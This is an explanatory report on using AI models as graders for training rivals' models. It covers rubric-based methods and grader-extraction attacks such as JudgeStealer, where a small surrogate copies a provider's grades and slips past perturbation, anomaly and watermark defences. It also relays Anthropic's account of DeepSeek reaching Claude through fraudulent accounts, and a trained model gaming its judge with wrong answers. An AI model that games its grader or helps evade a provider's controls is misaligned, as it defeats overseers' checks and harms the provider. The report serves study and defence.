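For shorter answers with a good marking scheme, a stronger grader may add almost nothing. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, grade the same answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between answers explained 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2 per cent. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much the same scores. A grader's price therefore mattered little, but all of these models are closed, so the experiment did not test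 open-weight graders. It also had no human graders, although an empty answer sheet always scored zero and the official answers scored close to full marks.

Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer in the prompt, reliability stayed the same (0.888, where 1 means that the graders are interchangeable). When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and the scores rose by 7.4 per cent of full marks. A rival could therefore get grades more cheaply than by harvesting them. It could copy one good answer to each question from the provider and have an inexpensive local model grade the rival's answers against it. Gunjal and colleagues' results support this, since ratings against a reference answer produced a much better model than ratings without one. But a copied answer is less trustworthy than an official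 one, and an error in it would affect every grade based on it.

A large general-purpose model is also not always the best grader. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long texts, most of the leading systems were reward models that output a number directly. Many powerful prompted models got only middling results, although they did better on reasoning tasks.

A more accurate grader may not produce better training results. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. With true-or-false verdicts, the larger grader produced a better model in seven of eight comparisons, but the biggest gain was only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10. These ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings they checked, yet gave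 better training results in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. Many of the training gains were small compared with the variation between runs, but the results give little support to the idea that the most accurate grader is always worth paying for.

The provider's model grades long agent tasks and hard cases better than a rival's grader does. On shorter answers, a rival with a good rubric or reference answer can probably do nearly as well with its own grader.

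### Errors of the rival's own model

A copied answer contains none of the rival model's mistakes. Suppose the model tends to recommend ibuprofen to people on warfarin. Claude's answers to the same question would show a better response but would not mark this recommendation as an error. A low grade on the model's own answer would reduce the reward for making it. Grades also train the model on text it actually produces. A model trained only to continue good answers may continue poorly after its own early mistake, which can spoil the rest of a long reply.

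However, a grade carries much less information than a long answer. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the three yes-or-no verdicts on a warfarin answer carry at most 3 bits. If a grader gives only sevens and eights, equally often, each score carries just 1 bit. At an assumed 2 bits per token, a 500-token answer would carry 1,000 bits, about 300 times the most a single score can carry.

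*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument from Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines. A reward for a whole answer supplies a fixed amount of information regardless of the answer's length, while a training target for each token supplies more as the answer gets longer. Lu and Thinking Machines report that token-by-token training on the student's own text matched reinforcement learning in about 7 to 10 times fewer steps. This method gives detailed guidance and corrects the student's own errors, but it needs the stronger model's token probabilities for the student's text, which a rival who sees only the provider's replies does not have.

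Counting bits overstates the advantage of copied answers, because many of their bits record wording choices that don't affect quality. A grade contains few bits, but they all concern how good the rival's answer is. Bhattarai and colleagues' model learned more from rubric grades than from example answers, although the same grader scored its answers in both training and testing.

A more serious limitation is that a low score doesn't show the model what to write instead. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions, more than 83 per cent of the prompts had at least one criterion that none of the model's answers met, so no difference between the answers could teach the model to meet it. Similarly, none of the warfarin answers A, B and C names an alternative to ibuprofen, so their grades cannot teach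 the model to name one, though a single copied answer that included one could.

Even when one answer meets the criterion, the total score can hide that fact. A fourth answer, D, might send the reader to a doctor and name paracetamol but omit the bleeding risk. The four scores would then be 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.525. D is the only answer that names an alternative, but its score is below the mean, which gives it an advantage of −0.14, so training makes it less likely. Xia and colleagues found criteria suppressed in this way for more than 57 per cent of the prompts. Separate verdicts on each criterion would at least let a rival detect the problem.

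Grades correct the rival model's own errors, but mostly those it already avoids some of the time. Copied answers are more useful for teaching it things it never does.

### Going beyond imitation

A model that imitated the provider's answers perfectly would only match the provider's model. Training against a grader doesn't have this built-in limit, because it reinforces the best answers the model being trained finds, and the grader may correctly give high scores to answers better than any it would write itself.

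Zhang and colleagues show that graders can pick out answers much better than a model's usual ones. When a grader chose among 4 answers to each question, its choice scored on average 7.8 points higher than a single attempt. With 40 answers, the gain was 17.2 points. The model could already produce those better answers, and training on them could make them more common. Showing that a rival could overtake the provider would instead require comparing the trained model's answers with the grader's own best answers.

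Progress also stops when the grader can't tell good answers from better ones, because a model trained with GRPO then learns either nothing or random grading errors. A rival that has nearly caught up with the provider would run into this problem most often, because most of its answers would already be good.

There is some evidence that graders are weak at this task. Six of Lin's examination questions had no published rubric, and on these the average scores for different models' answers had a standard deviation of only 0.043, compared with at least 0.22 on the other questions. The six were mostly free-form writing tasks, which may partly explain the narrow range. Sun, Cheng and colleagues asked graders to rate how well an agent's actions had served the user's intent in successful runs. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 52.9 per cent on a measure where giving every run the same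 valid rating would earn 50. The graders ranked the runs somewhat better than these figures suggest, but they gave most runs the top rating.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers, which avoids the grader's limits. The program checks only what the developer can specify, so it may accept a correct final answer reached through bad reasoning. Even so, a rival with many checkable problems has little reason to collect grades for them, and more reason to collect grades for problems without known answers.

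### Yes-or-no verdicts on unlabelled mathematics

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a model's verdicts to train smaller models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The small model wrote a solution, and a judge model had to say whether it was correct, with "Yes" or "No" as the only permitted replies. The reward came from the probabilities of the two words:

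reward = σ( [ log p(Yes) − log p(No) ] ÷ τ )

The constant τ controls how sharply the reward rises with the judge's confidence. If τ is 1 and the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the solution earns a reward of 0.8. A reward below a chosen threshold becomes zero. The reward keeps more information than a bare "Yes" and takes the judge only one step of computation. But a rival who receives only text from a provider could not calculate it.

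Before training, the team gave the judges 200 pairs of solutions to problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B gave the correct solution a higher reward in 88.0 per cent of the pairs, but in only 74.5 per cent when it scored solutions from 1 to 10 against a general rubric.

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the researchers trained Galactica-125M, a very small model with 125 million parameters, and tested it on GSM8K:

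| Training signal | Training problems | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 7,356 | 25.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with known answers | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge's verdicts | about 385,500 | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with GPT-4's answers as the key | about 385,500 | 36.0% |
| Verdicts combined with a trained classifier's scores | about 385,500 | 40.7% |

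Training on the judge's verdicts worked better than training on the known answers, but it used about 52 times as many problems. The comparison with GPT-4 is more useful for a rival. On the same large set of problems, GPT-4's answers were a better training signal than Qwen3-8B's verdicts, even though some of those answers were wrong. The training rewarded Galactica for reaching the same result as GPT-4, so it still learned from its own attempts. In mathematics, copied answers can therefore correct the model's own errors without any grades. However, the answers and verdicts came from different models, and GPT-4's verdicts might have worked better than Qwen3-8B's.

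The best result, 40.7 per cent, came from combining the verdicts with scores from a classifier already trained on GSM8K solutions, so it relied on more than unlabelled problems and a general-purpose judge.

The gains on harder problems were modest. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with verdicts from Qwen3.5-9B, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a second collection of competition problems. Qwen3-0.6B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 9.2 to 15.5 per cent, and to 16.7 per cent when the team also rewarded known answers. With a larger student, Galactica-6.7B, adding verdicts to known answers raised the GSM8K score only from 69.1 to 70.4 per cent.

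When the small model was trained on verdicts alone, in some runs its reward stayed high while its share of correct answers collapsed, because it had found wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding some problems with known answers prevented this. A rival that relied on harvested verdicts would need a similar independent check.

### Training on the rubric without a grader

Rezaei and colleagues found a use for rubrics that requires no grading during training. They first gave four models medical and science questions from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, and then repeated the questions with the rubric in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of the rubric's points that each model earned:

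| Model | Medicine | With rubric | Science | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

The gains of roughly 30 to 45 percentage points are unsurprising, since the models had seen what the grader would look for. The gains still show that the models could write much better answers once they knew what to include. Rezaei and colleagues trained the models to make some of these improvements without the rubric.

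The model in training, called the student, writes an answer after seeing only the question. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the question, the rubric and the student's answer. At each token, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

loss = average over all tokens of D( student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities )

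D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For the warfarin question, a teacher given "states the bleeding risk" should assign more probability to words that introduce a warning. The student receives this guidance on its own text. Because the guidance comes at every token, it addresses the objection about how much information grades carry.

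The researchers compared the method with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to grade answers during GRPO training and GPT-5.4 to grade the final test. On average, scores rose by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science with the rubric method, and by 5.9 and 4.5 with GRPO. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. However, GRPO needed about a million grading calls for the 12,519 medical prompts, while the rubric method needed none. A rival could therefore ask a provider to write one rubric for each prompt and never request a grade.

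Rezaei and colleagues estimate that training gave the students only about 20 per cent in medicine, and 11 per cent in science, of the gain from seeing the rubric. These shares are rough, because the paper gives different starting scores for the same models in its two comparisons. The rubric was a better guide for the teacher than an example answer the same model had written with the rubric's help. For Qwen2.5-7B in medicine, the best scores were 36.8 with the rubric and 34.0 with the example. An example answer may leave out some of the criteria the rubric lists.

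GRPO also led the model to make more claims, and a larger share of them were false. In an automated check of Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers, the average number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4 with GRPO and to 25.8 with the rubric method. The share of false claims rose from 30.5 to 45.1 per cent with GRPO and to 35.1 per cent with the rubric method. A language model did the checking, so the exact figures are uncertain.

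Using a better grader changed the comparison in science but not in medicine. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini during training, GRPO scored 39.2 in science, compared with 35.9 for the rubric method. In medicine the two were almost equal, at 36.7 and 36.8. Good grades can therefore add something that the rubric's text alone does not.

Xia and colleagues used a similar method to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the rubric text alone, but its rubric scores fell. Their result may be worse partly because their teacher changed along with the student, whereas Rezaei and colleagues kept theirs frozen. Xia and colleagues had more success using the rubric to supplement GRPO, adding guidance on criteria that no answer had met and protecting useful passages in low-scoring answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, this combination scored an average of 3.2 points higher than GRPO alone and reached GRPO's final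 level in about half as many training steps.

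## Copying the grader itself

The rubric method of Rezaei and colleagues avoids grading calls during training, but a rival that wants to score new answers still needs a grader. It can get one through grader extraction, which means sending questions and answers to the provider's model, storing the grades, and training a local model, the surrogate, to reproduce them. The rival can then grade as many answers as it likes, without fees and without the provider seeing. The surrogate may be a reward model that outputs a number or a small language model that writes its verdict.

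Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for copying a model through its public interface, and they call the copied model the victim. Some attacks try to recover internal parts, such as the model's parameters. Grader extraction copies only behaviour, so the surrogate can have a different architecture from the provider's model and far fewer parameters.

### Measuring a copy

Suppose that the provider's grader scores the four warfarin answers from 1 to 10, and a surrogate scores the same answers:

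| Answer | Provider's grader | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Sun and colleagues measure the resemblance in several ways:

- Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both. Here it is two out of four, or 50 per cent.
- Agreement within one point also counts answer E, which makes 75 per cent.
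- Mean error is the average difference between the scores, here (1 + 0 + 0 + 3) ÷ 4 = 1 point.
- Pairwise agreement is the share of comparisons with the same verdict (first answer better, second better, or a tie). The surrogate wrongly places C above B, so it matches five of the six comparisons, or 83 per cent.
- Ranking agreement is the share of complete rankings that the surrogate reproduces. Sun and colleagues rank three answers at a time, which allows 13 different rankings if ties count.

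The most useful measure depends on how the rival will use the surrogate. A surrogate that scored every answer two points too low would have zero exact agreement with the original, but it would rank every pair of answers as the original does. It would work as well as the original in GRPO, where constant errors cancel out. If the rival kept only answers above a fixed score, though, it would throw away many good ones.

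All of these measures compare the surrogate with the provider's grader, so they do not show whether either is correct. A perfect copy of GPT-4o-mini would also give nearly full marks to the answer about bone marrow that contradicted its rubric. For yes-or-no verdicts, suppose that the provider's grader is right with probability p and the surrogate agrees with it with probability a. If the surrogate is equally likely to disagree with right and wrong verdicts, then

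surrogate's accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − a)

With p at 0.9 and a at 0.8, the surrogate is right 74 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would be 70 per cent if it disagreed only with correct verdicts, and 90 per cent if it disagreed with all the wrong ones. Telling these cases apart requires labels from people or some other independent source.

Agreement also needs a baseline. If a grader gives 80 per cent of answers a 7, 8 or 9, a program that always returns 8 will be within one point of the grader 80 per cent of the time. Two capable models may also agree without any copying, as Lin's graders did when they marked the Taiwanese examinations. A fair test therefore compares the surrogate's agreement with the grader to that of the same small model before training.

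### Open graders built on GPT-4's judgments

Researchers were training graders on another company's grades well before anyone studied the practice as an attack. In 2023 several groups used OpenAI's GPT-4 to build open graders and datasets, and published their work. (Whether OpenAI's terms allowed this is a separate question.)

*UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced one of the best-known datasets. The instructions came from existing collections, and four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each one. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), the full set has 63,967 instructions and 255,864 answers. GPT-4 rated every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, for a total of about a million ratings.

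A reward model trained only on these grades predicted human preferences more accurately than earlier open reward models, by over 6.3 per cent on average. This is better evidence than agreement with GPT-4 would be, because the test compares the model's predictions with people's choices.

Other developers turned the scores into pairs for DPO. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a common version, in which the answer with the highest overall score is labeled preferred and a random one of the other three is labeled rejected. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the original prompts but chooses more carefully which answers to have graded, and reports substantial improvements over the original dataset.

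While UltraFeedback applies the same four criteria to every answer, *Prometheus* (2023) presents a grader, built on Meta's Llama 2, that applies whatever rubric the user supplies. The grader's prompt contains the question, the answer, a reference answer worth 5 points, a criterion, and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. Prometheus learned to explain its assessment in written feedback before giving a score, and to apply criteria that change from one example to the next.

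*JudgeLM* (2023) describes graders with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, all trained on GPT-4's judgments. Their agreement with GPT-4 exceeded 90 per cent, higher than the agreement between people. The smallest could judge 5,000 samples in three minutes on eight GPUs. The high agreement doesn't make JudgeLM a better judge than a person, because it was trained to reproduce one model's preferences, while two sensible people can disagree about which answer is better. Its developers also had to deal with biases that fine-tuning can leave in a grader, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt.

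### Learning to write the rubric as well

More recent projects train a small model to write the rubric before judging the answers. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started from pairs of answers in which one was already known to be better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini compared the answers in each pair and wrote criteria that would explain the difference. Some were "hard rules" taken from the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and others were general principles, such as staying focused. The team kept a rubric only if a model using it picked the better answer. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the judgments.

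The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and the other to judge with them. They tested the pair on ten sets of comparisons with known preferences:

| Grader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, majority of five verdicts | 73.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini writing rubrics, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judging | 71.3 |

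Training closed about nine-tenths of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the two commercial models, and with five votes the trained grader overtook them. The filter removed judgments that contradicted the known preferences, so the grader learned from those preferences as well as from the commercial models. Some of the preferences came from UltraFeedback and therefore originated with GPT-4.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also used their grader to train another model. It chose the better and worse answers for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

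| Test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| InfoBench (open-ended instructions) | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, average | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| WildBench | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| HealthBench | 21.6 | 23.8 |

These gains show that a small grader trained on other models' judgments can improve another model. Its advantage over existing open graders is less clear, because DPO with Skywork, an open reward model, averaged 47.9 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, only 0.7 points lower. Fine-tuning on distilled answers reduced the average from 41.0 to 32.8, so in this comparison preferences were a much better training signal than copied answers. All the preference training used DPO on pairs collected beforehand. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because the model could learn to produce answers that the grader overrates.

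A grader of this kind may need only a few thousand training examples. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled their data from the 35,600 examples in OpenRubrics and used the open-weight Qwen3-235B as the teacher. The teacher first listed each answer's strengths and faults, quoting the relevant passages, and then wrote a short rubric explaining why one answer was better. The researchers used 3,000 of these rubrics to train a Qwen3-8B model to write rubrics, and 3,000 judgments to train another Qwen3-8B model to judge answers.

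| Method | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B judging without a rubric | 76.4% |
| Trained rubric writer, without the teacher's comparison of answers | 79.0% |
| Trained rubric writer, with the comparison | 85.8% |
| Trained rubric writer and trained judge | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the rubrics, since training the judge added only 1.2 points. In one example, the untrained judge chose a long, heavily formatted company summary that broke off mid-sentence. The rubric writer made completeness a criterion, and the grader then chose the shorter, complete summary. Training the rubric writer on 1,000 examples gave an average accuracy of 85.6 per cent, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 86.0.

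Some of a grader's standards can fit into a prompt, with no training. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model derive criteria from 70 preference pairs, removed the redundant ones, and grouped the remaining 60 or so under five headings. With this list in its prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91 per cent on RewardBench2, a test of reward models, 6.54 points higher than without it. A Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20 per cent.

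The team took preference pairs from two sources, one of which was UltraFeedback, where the scores come from GPT-4. A rival could try the same method on a few dozen verdicts from a provider. But the benchmark measures general judgment, so the result does not show that 70 pairs are enough to reproduce one grader's peculiarities.

### How JudgeStealer works

In JudgeStealer, published in August 2026, Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce the judgments of five models as closely as possible from a small number of replies. The targets were two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5; two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro; and UniRRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They treated all five as black boxes. Their main surrogates were Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

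The questions came from Alpaca and GPT4All, two public collections of general instructions. For each question, the researchers picked three models at random from a pool of 25 and collected one answer from each. Extraction then took four steps:

1. The provider's model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.
2. The surrogate trained on these scores.
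3. A program converted the scores into comparisons and rankings, with no further calls to the provider's model.
4. The surrogate trained on the comparisons and the rankings, and then on all three kinds of data together.

If the three answers scored 8, 5 and 3, the conversion would produce three comparisons and one ranking, so three calls would supply seven training examples, including the original scores. The method depends on graders being fairly consistent across formats. Rankings and comparisons derived from scores each matched direct ones about 89 per cent of the time.

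The second step also takes account of the order of the scores. Ordinary training would treat a prediction of 7 as just as wrong as a prediction of 1 when the correct score is 8. JudgeStealer moves part of the training target to neighbouring scores:

target = (1 − λ) · (all weight on the given score) + λ · (a bell curve centred on that score)

The value of λ starts at 0.10 and changes during training. At 0.10, a score of 8 puts about 94 per cent of the weight on 8 and 2.4 per cent each on 7 and 9.

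The joint training at the end prevents the surrogate from losing its ability to score while it learns to compare. Without this training, exact agreement with GPT-5.4 on Alpaca fell from 38.3 to 27.3 per cent.

### How closely the surrogates matched

The Qwen3-1.7B surrogate gave these results against the four general-purpose models:

| Provider's model | Questions | Exact score | Within one point | Mean error | Pairwise | Ranking |
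|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Alpaca | 38.3% | 59.1% | 1.78 | 77.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT4All | 36.1% | 61.0% | 1.61 | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alpaca | 38.3% | 60.0% | 1.48 | 76.2% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT4All | 45.0% | 67.0% | 1.22 | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alpaca | 39.3% | 67.3% | 1.27 | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT4All | 35.3% | 64.0% | 1.51 | 85.8% | 71.0% |
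| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Alpaca | 50.0% | 59.3% | 1.85 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT4All | 54.0% | 73.3% | 1.33 | 87.0% | 71.7% |

UniRRM gives decimal scores from 1 to 5, so exact agreement does not apply. The surrogate had a mean error of 0.64 points. It matched 83.6 per cent of UniRRM's comparisons and picked the same best answer out of three in 79.7 per cent of cases.

Copying GPT-5.4's grading on Alpaca took 600 scores, three for each of 200 questions, and about 66 minutes on one server. At GPT-4o's price in the comparison above, 600 scores would cost about $1.73. GPT-5.4 may cost more, but the provider's fees are hardly an obstacle at this scale.

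Larger surrogates copied the grader more closely. On Alpaca, a Qwen surrogate with 8 billion parameters matched 45 per cent of the exact scores and 88 per cent of the comparisons. With 32 billion parameters, the figures were 50 and 90 per cent. The match on comparisons is about as high as one could expect, since graders' scores and comparisons agree only about 89 per cent of the time on average.

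When GPT-5.4 explained its reasoning before grading and the surrogate also trained on the explanations, JudgeStealer's pairwise agreement on Alpaca rose from 77.1 to 87.7 per cent, but exact agreement hardly changed. Pairwise agreement rose even more for a simple baseline that sent random questions in all three formats, from 56.3 to 85.2 per cent. The explanations therefore made a bigger difference to pairwise agreement than JudgeStealer's own techniques did. However, Qwen3-8B wrote the explanations for JudgeStealer's derived comparisons, so not all of the reasoning came from GPT-5.4.

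### Limits of the evidence

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues report accuracy of up to 73.3 per cent for scores, along with 87.0 per cent for comparisons and 71.6 per cent for rankings. All three figures come from the copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPT4All, the most successful of the eight tests in the table. The figure for scores measures agreement within one point, and exact agreement was 54.0 per cent. The two closed models were harder to copy.

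The errors can also be large. On Alpaca, 38.3 per cent of the surrogate's scores matched GPT-5.4's exactly and 20.8 per cent were off by one point. The mean error was 1.78 points, so the other 41 per cent were off by about 3.8 points on average. On a ten-point scale, that is roughly the difference between a good answer and a poor one.

JudgeStealer outperformed its baselines in all but five of the 384 comparisons in the main results table (the paper's text gives the total as 480). Random querying did better in those five, which included both pairwise tests against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Alpaca. In a separate test, the team used all 600 queries to GPT-5.4 for random direct comparisons. The resulting surrogate matched 83.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's pairwise verdicts on Alpaca, compared with 77.1 per cent for JudgeStealer, but JudgeStealer led on GPT4All by 78.3 per cent to 75.3. A rival that needs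 only pairwise verdicts may therefore do just as well as JudgeStealer by asking the grader for them directly.

Some of the other baselines were too weak to be informative. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would match a third of the comparisons. In one test against Claude, a surrogate trained with LoRD, an earlier extraction method, matched 1.9 per cent, which suggests that it often failed to return a valid verdict. A surrogate trained only on GPT-5.4's scores had a similar problem, matching 17.1 per cent of pairwise verdicts on Alpaca when it had to compare two answers directly. A rival could have avoided this by having the surrogate score both answers and comparing the scores.

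The most important baseline missing from JudgeStealer is the surrogate before training. Without it, the results don't show how much of the agreement came from GPT-5.4's grades and how much existed before training. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4 per cent in the CDRRM comparison without any training as a grader, although those tests used different questions and labels. Xie, Zhao and colleagues did include this baseline, and their trained classifier matched GPT-4o's verdicts far more closely than the untrained model did, so training can transfer a good deal of a grader's judgment.

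The answers may also have been unusually easy to compare. The pool of 25 models ranged from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so many pairs probably differed clearly in quality. GRPO compares several answers from one model, which tend to be much more alike. A surrogate that reliably distinguishes strong models' answers from weak models' answers could still measure small improvements poorly.

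A surrogate for rubric-based training should also be able to apply new criteria. JudgeStealer's surrogates learned to imitate the provider's response to one general prompt with the same six qualities. Sun and colleagues did not test them on criteria written for a particular question, such as "states the bleeding risk". A rival could collect grades in Prometheus's format, which is designed for changing rubrics, but would probably need more varied data than JudgeStealer used. JudgeStealer's questions were also general instructions, while the provider's advantage seems to be greatest on long agent tasks and hard cases.

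Sun and colleagues did not compare the surrogates with human judgments or use the surrogates to train another model. OpenRubrics provides some evidence that a surrogate can be useful in training, but its grader used many more examples and known preferences. No one has tested whether a surrogate made from 600 grades would improve a rival's model or mainly teach it to exploit the surrogate's errors.

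The smallest extraction for GPT-5.4 used 0.5 per cent of a pool of 18,000 questions, or 90 questions. With three answers each, that makes 270 scores, or 135 if the 18,000 questions were split between the two datasets. The surrogate still came within one point about half the time and matched more than 70 per cent of comparisons.

JudgeStealer has a method for choosing the questions the surrogate should learn most from, but it picks the first 80 at random. At the smallest budget, the method could therefore have chosen only about ten of the 90 questions. Even with 600 scores, replacing the method with random selection lowered pairwise agreement only from 77.1 to 75.8 per cent on Alpaca and from 78.3 to 74.0 per cent on GPT4All. Much of the surrogate's resemblance to the grader seems not to depend on choosing the questions carefully.

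### Defence tests

Sun and colleagues tested whether existing defences would stop the extraction. One was output perturbation, which changes a model's output to make it less useful for training a copy. It had almost no effect:

| Surrogate | Defence | Exact score | Pairwise | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 49.9% | 80.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 49.8% | 80.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Off | 36.2% | 73.0% | 42.6% |
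| Llama-3.2-1B | On | 36.0% | 72.3% | 41.1% |

The perturbation had to leave the model useful for ordinary customers. For a grader, this means keeping the grades largely correct, which also keeps them useful for training the surrogate.

An anomaly detector also failed to flag the extraction queries, though in one of two cases the margin was very small.

The team's other test used a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that may carry over to models trained on its text. A watermark could help a provider prove that a surrogate came from its model, though it cannot prevent copying. The test's Z-score measures how far the pattern exceeds what chance would produce, and a score above 4 counts as detection. The watermarked model, Qwen3-32B, scored 6.9. The Qwen and Llama surrogates scored −0.22 and −0.26, so the test did not detect the watermark in either.

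Both scores were somewhat higher than without the watermark (−1.02 and −1.11), but still far below the threshold. This is expected for surrogates trained on scores, because a reply such as "7" involves almost no choice of words. A surrogate trained on long rationales would see much more watermarked text, so the pattern might survive better.

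## The reported DeepSeek campaign against Claude

Sun and colleagues copied graders in an experiment, using publicly available questions. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused competitors of taking Claude's outputs for training and said that grading was among the things DeepSeek had wanted. Almost everything the public knows about DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader comes from one line of that statement.

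### Anthropic's account

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of together generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers to get around this.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
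|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, rubric-based grading, "censorship-safe" alternatives to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer-use agents, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

The DeepSeek campaign, the only one in which Anthropic mentioned grading, was by far the smallest of the three, with about 0.9 per cent of the exchanges. Anthropic said all three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, but its list for DeepSeek includes neither tool use nor coding.

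DeepSeek's other two targets were closer to ordinary copying. For reasoning, it asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces examples another model can imitate. For censorship, it had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

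Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution of each campaign. It cited IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company.

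If this account is accurate, it is strong evidence of who sent the requests, much stronger than a resemblance between two models' answers, which can also come from similar training data. It is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek did with the replies, because Anthropic can see the requests for grades and the grades Claude returned, but not any training that used them.

Anthropic also left out most of the details that would show how important the grading was:

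- How many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading, and how many served the other two targets.
- What the rubrics covered and who wrote them. Claude itself could have written some.
- Whether Claude scored single answers, compared pairs or ranked groups, and whether it gave reasons.
- Whether DeepSeek used the grades as live rewards or stored them as labels for a reward model of its own.
- Which DeepSeek model the grades helped to train, and whether that model improved.

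Anthropic's logs might show whether DeepSeek used Claude's grades as live rewards, since only a live run would need grades throughout training. But Anthropic published neither the dates of DeepSeek's requests nor an example of a grading prompt. The one prompt it published, to illustrate the campaigns in general, is a request for Claude to act as a data analyst.

The statement's general explanation of such campaigns does not cover grading either. Anthropic wrote that their goal is to collect good answers for direct training or to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

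### What 150,000 exchanges could grade

The total still limits how much grading DeepSeek could have done. Suppose that every exchange was a grading request and that Claude scored one answer each time. If DeepSeek used GRPO with eight answers to each prompt, the grades would cover

150,000 ÷ 8 = 18,750 prompts

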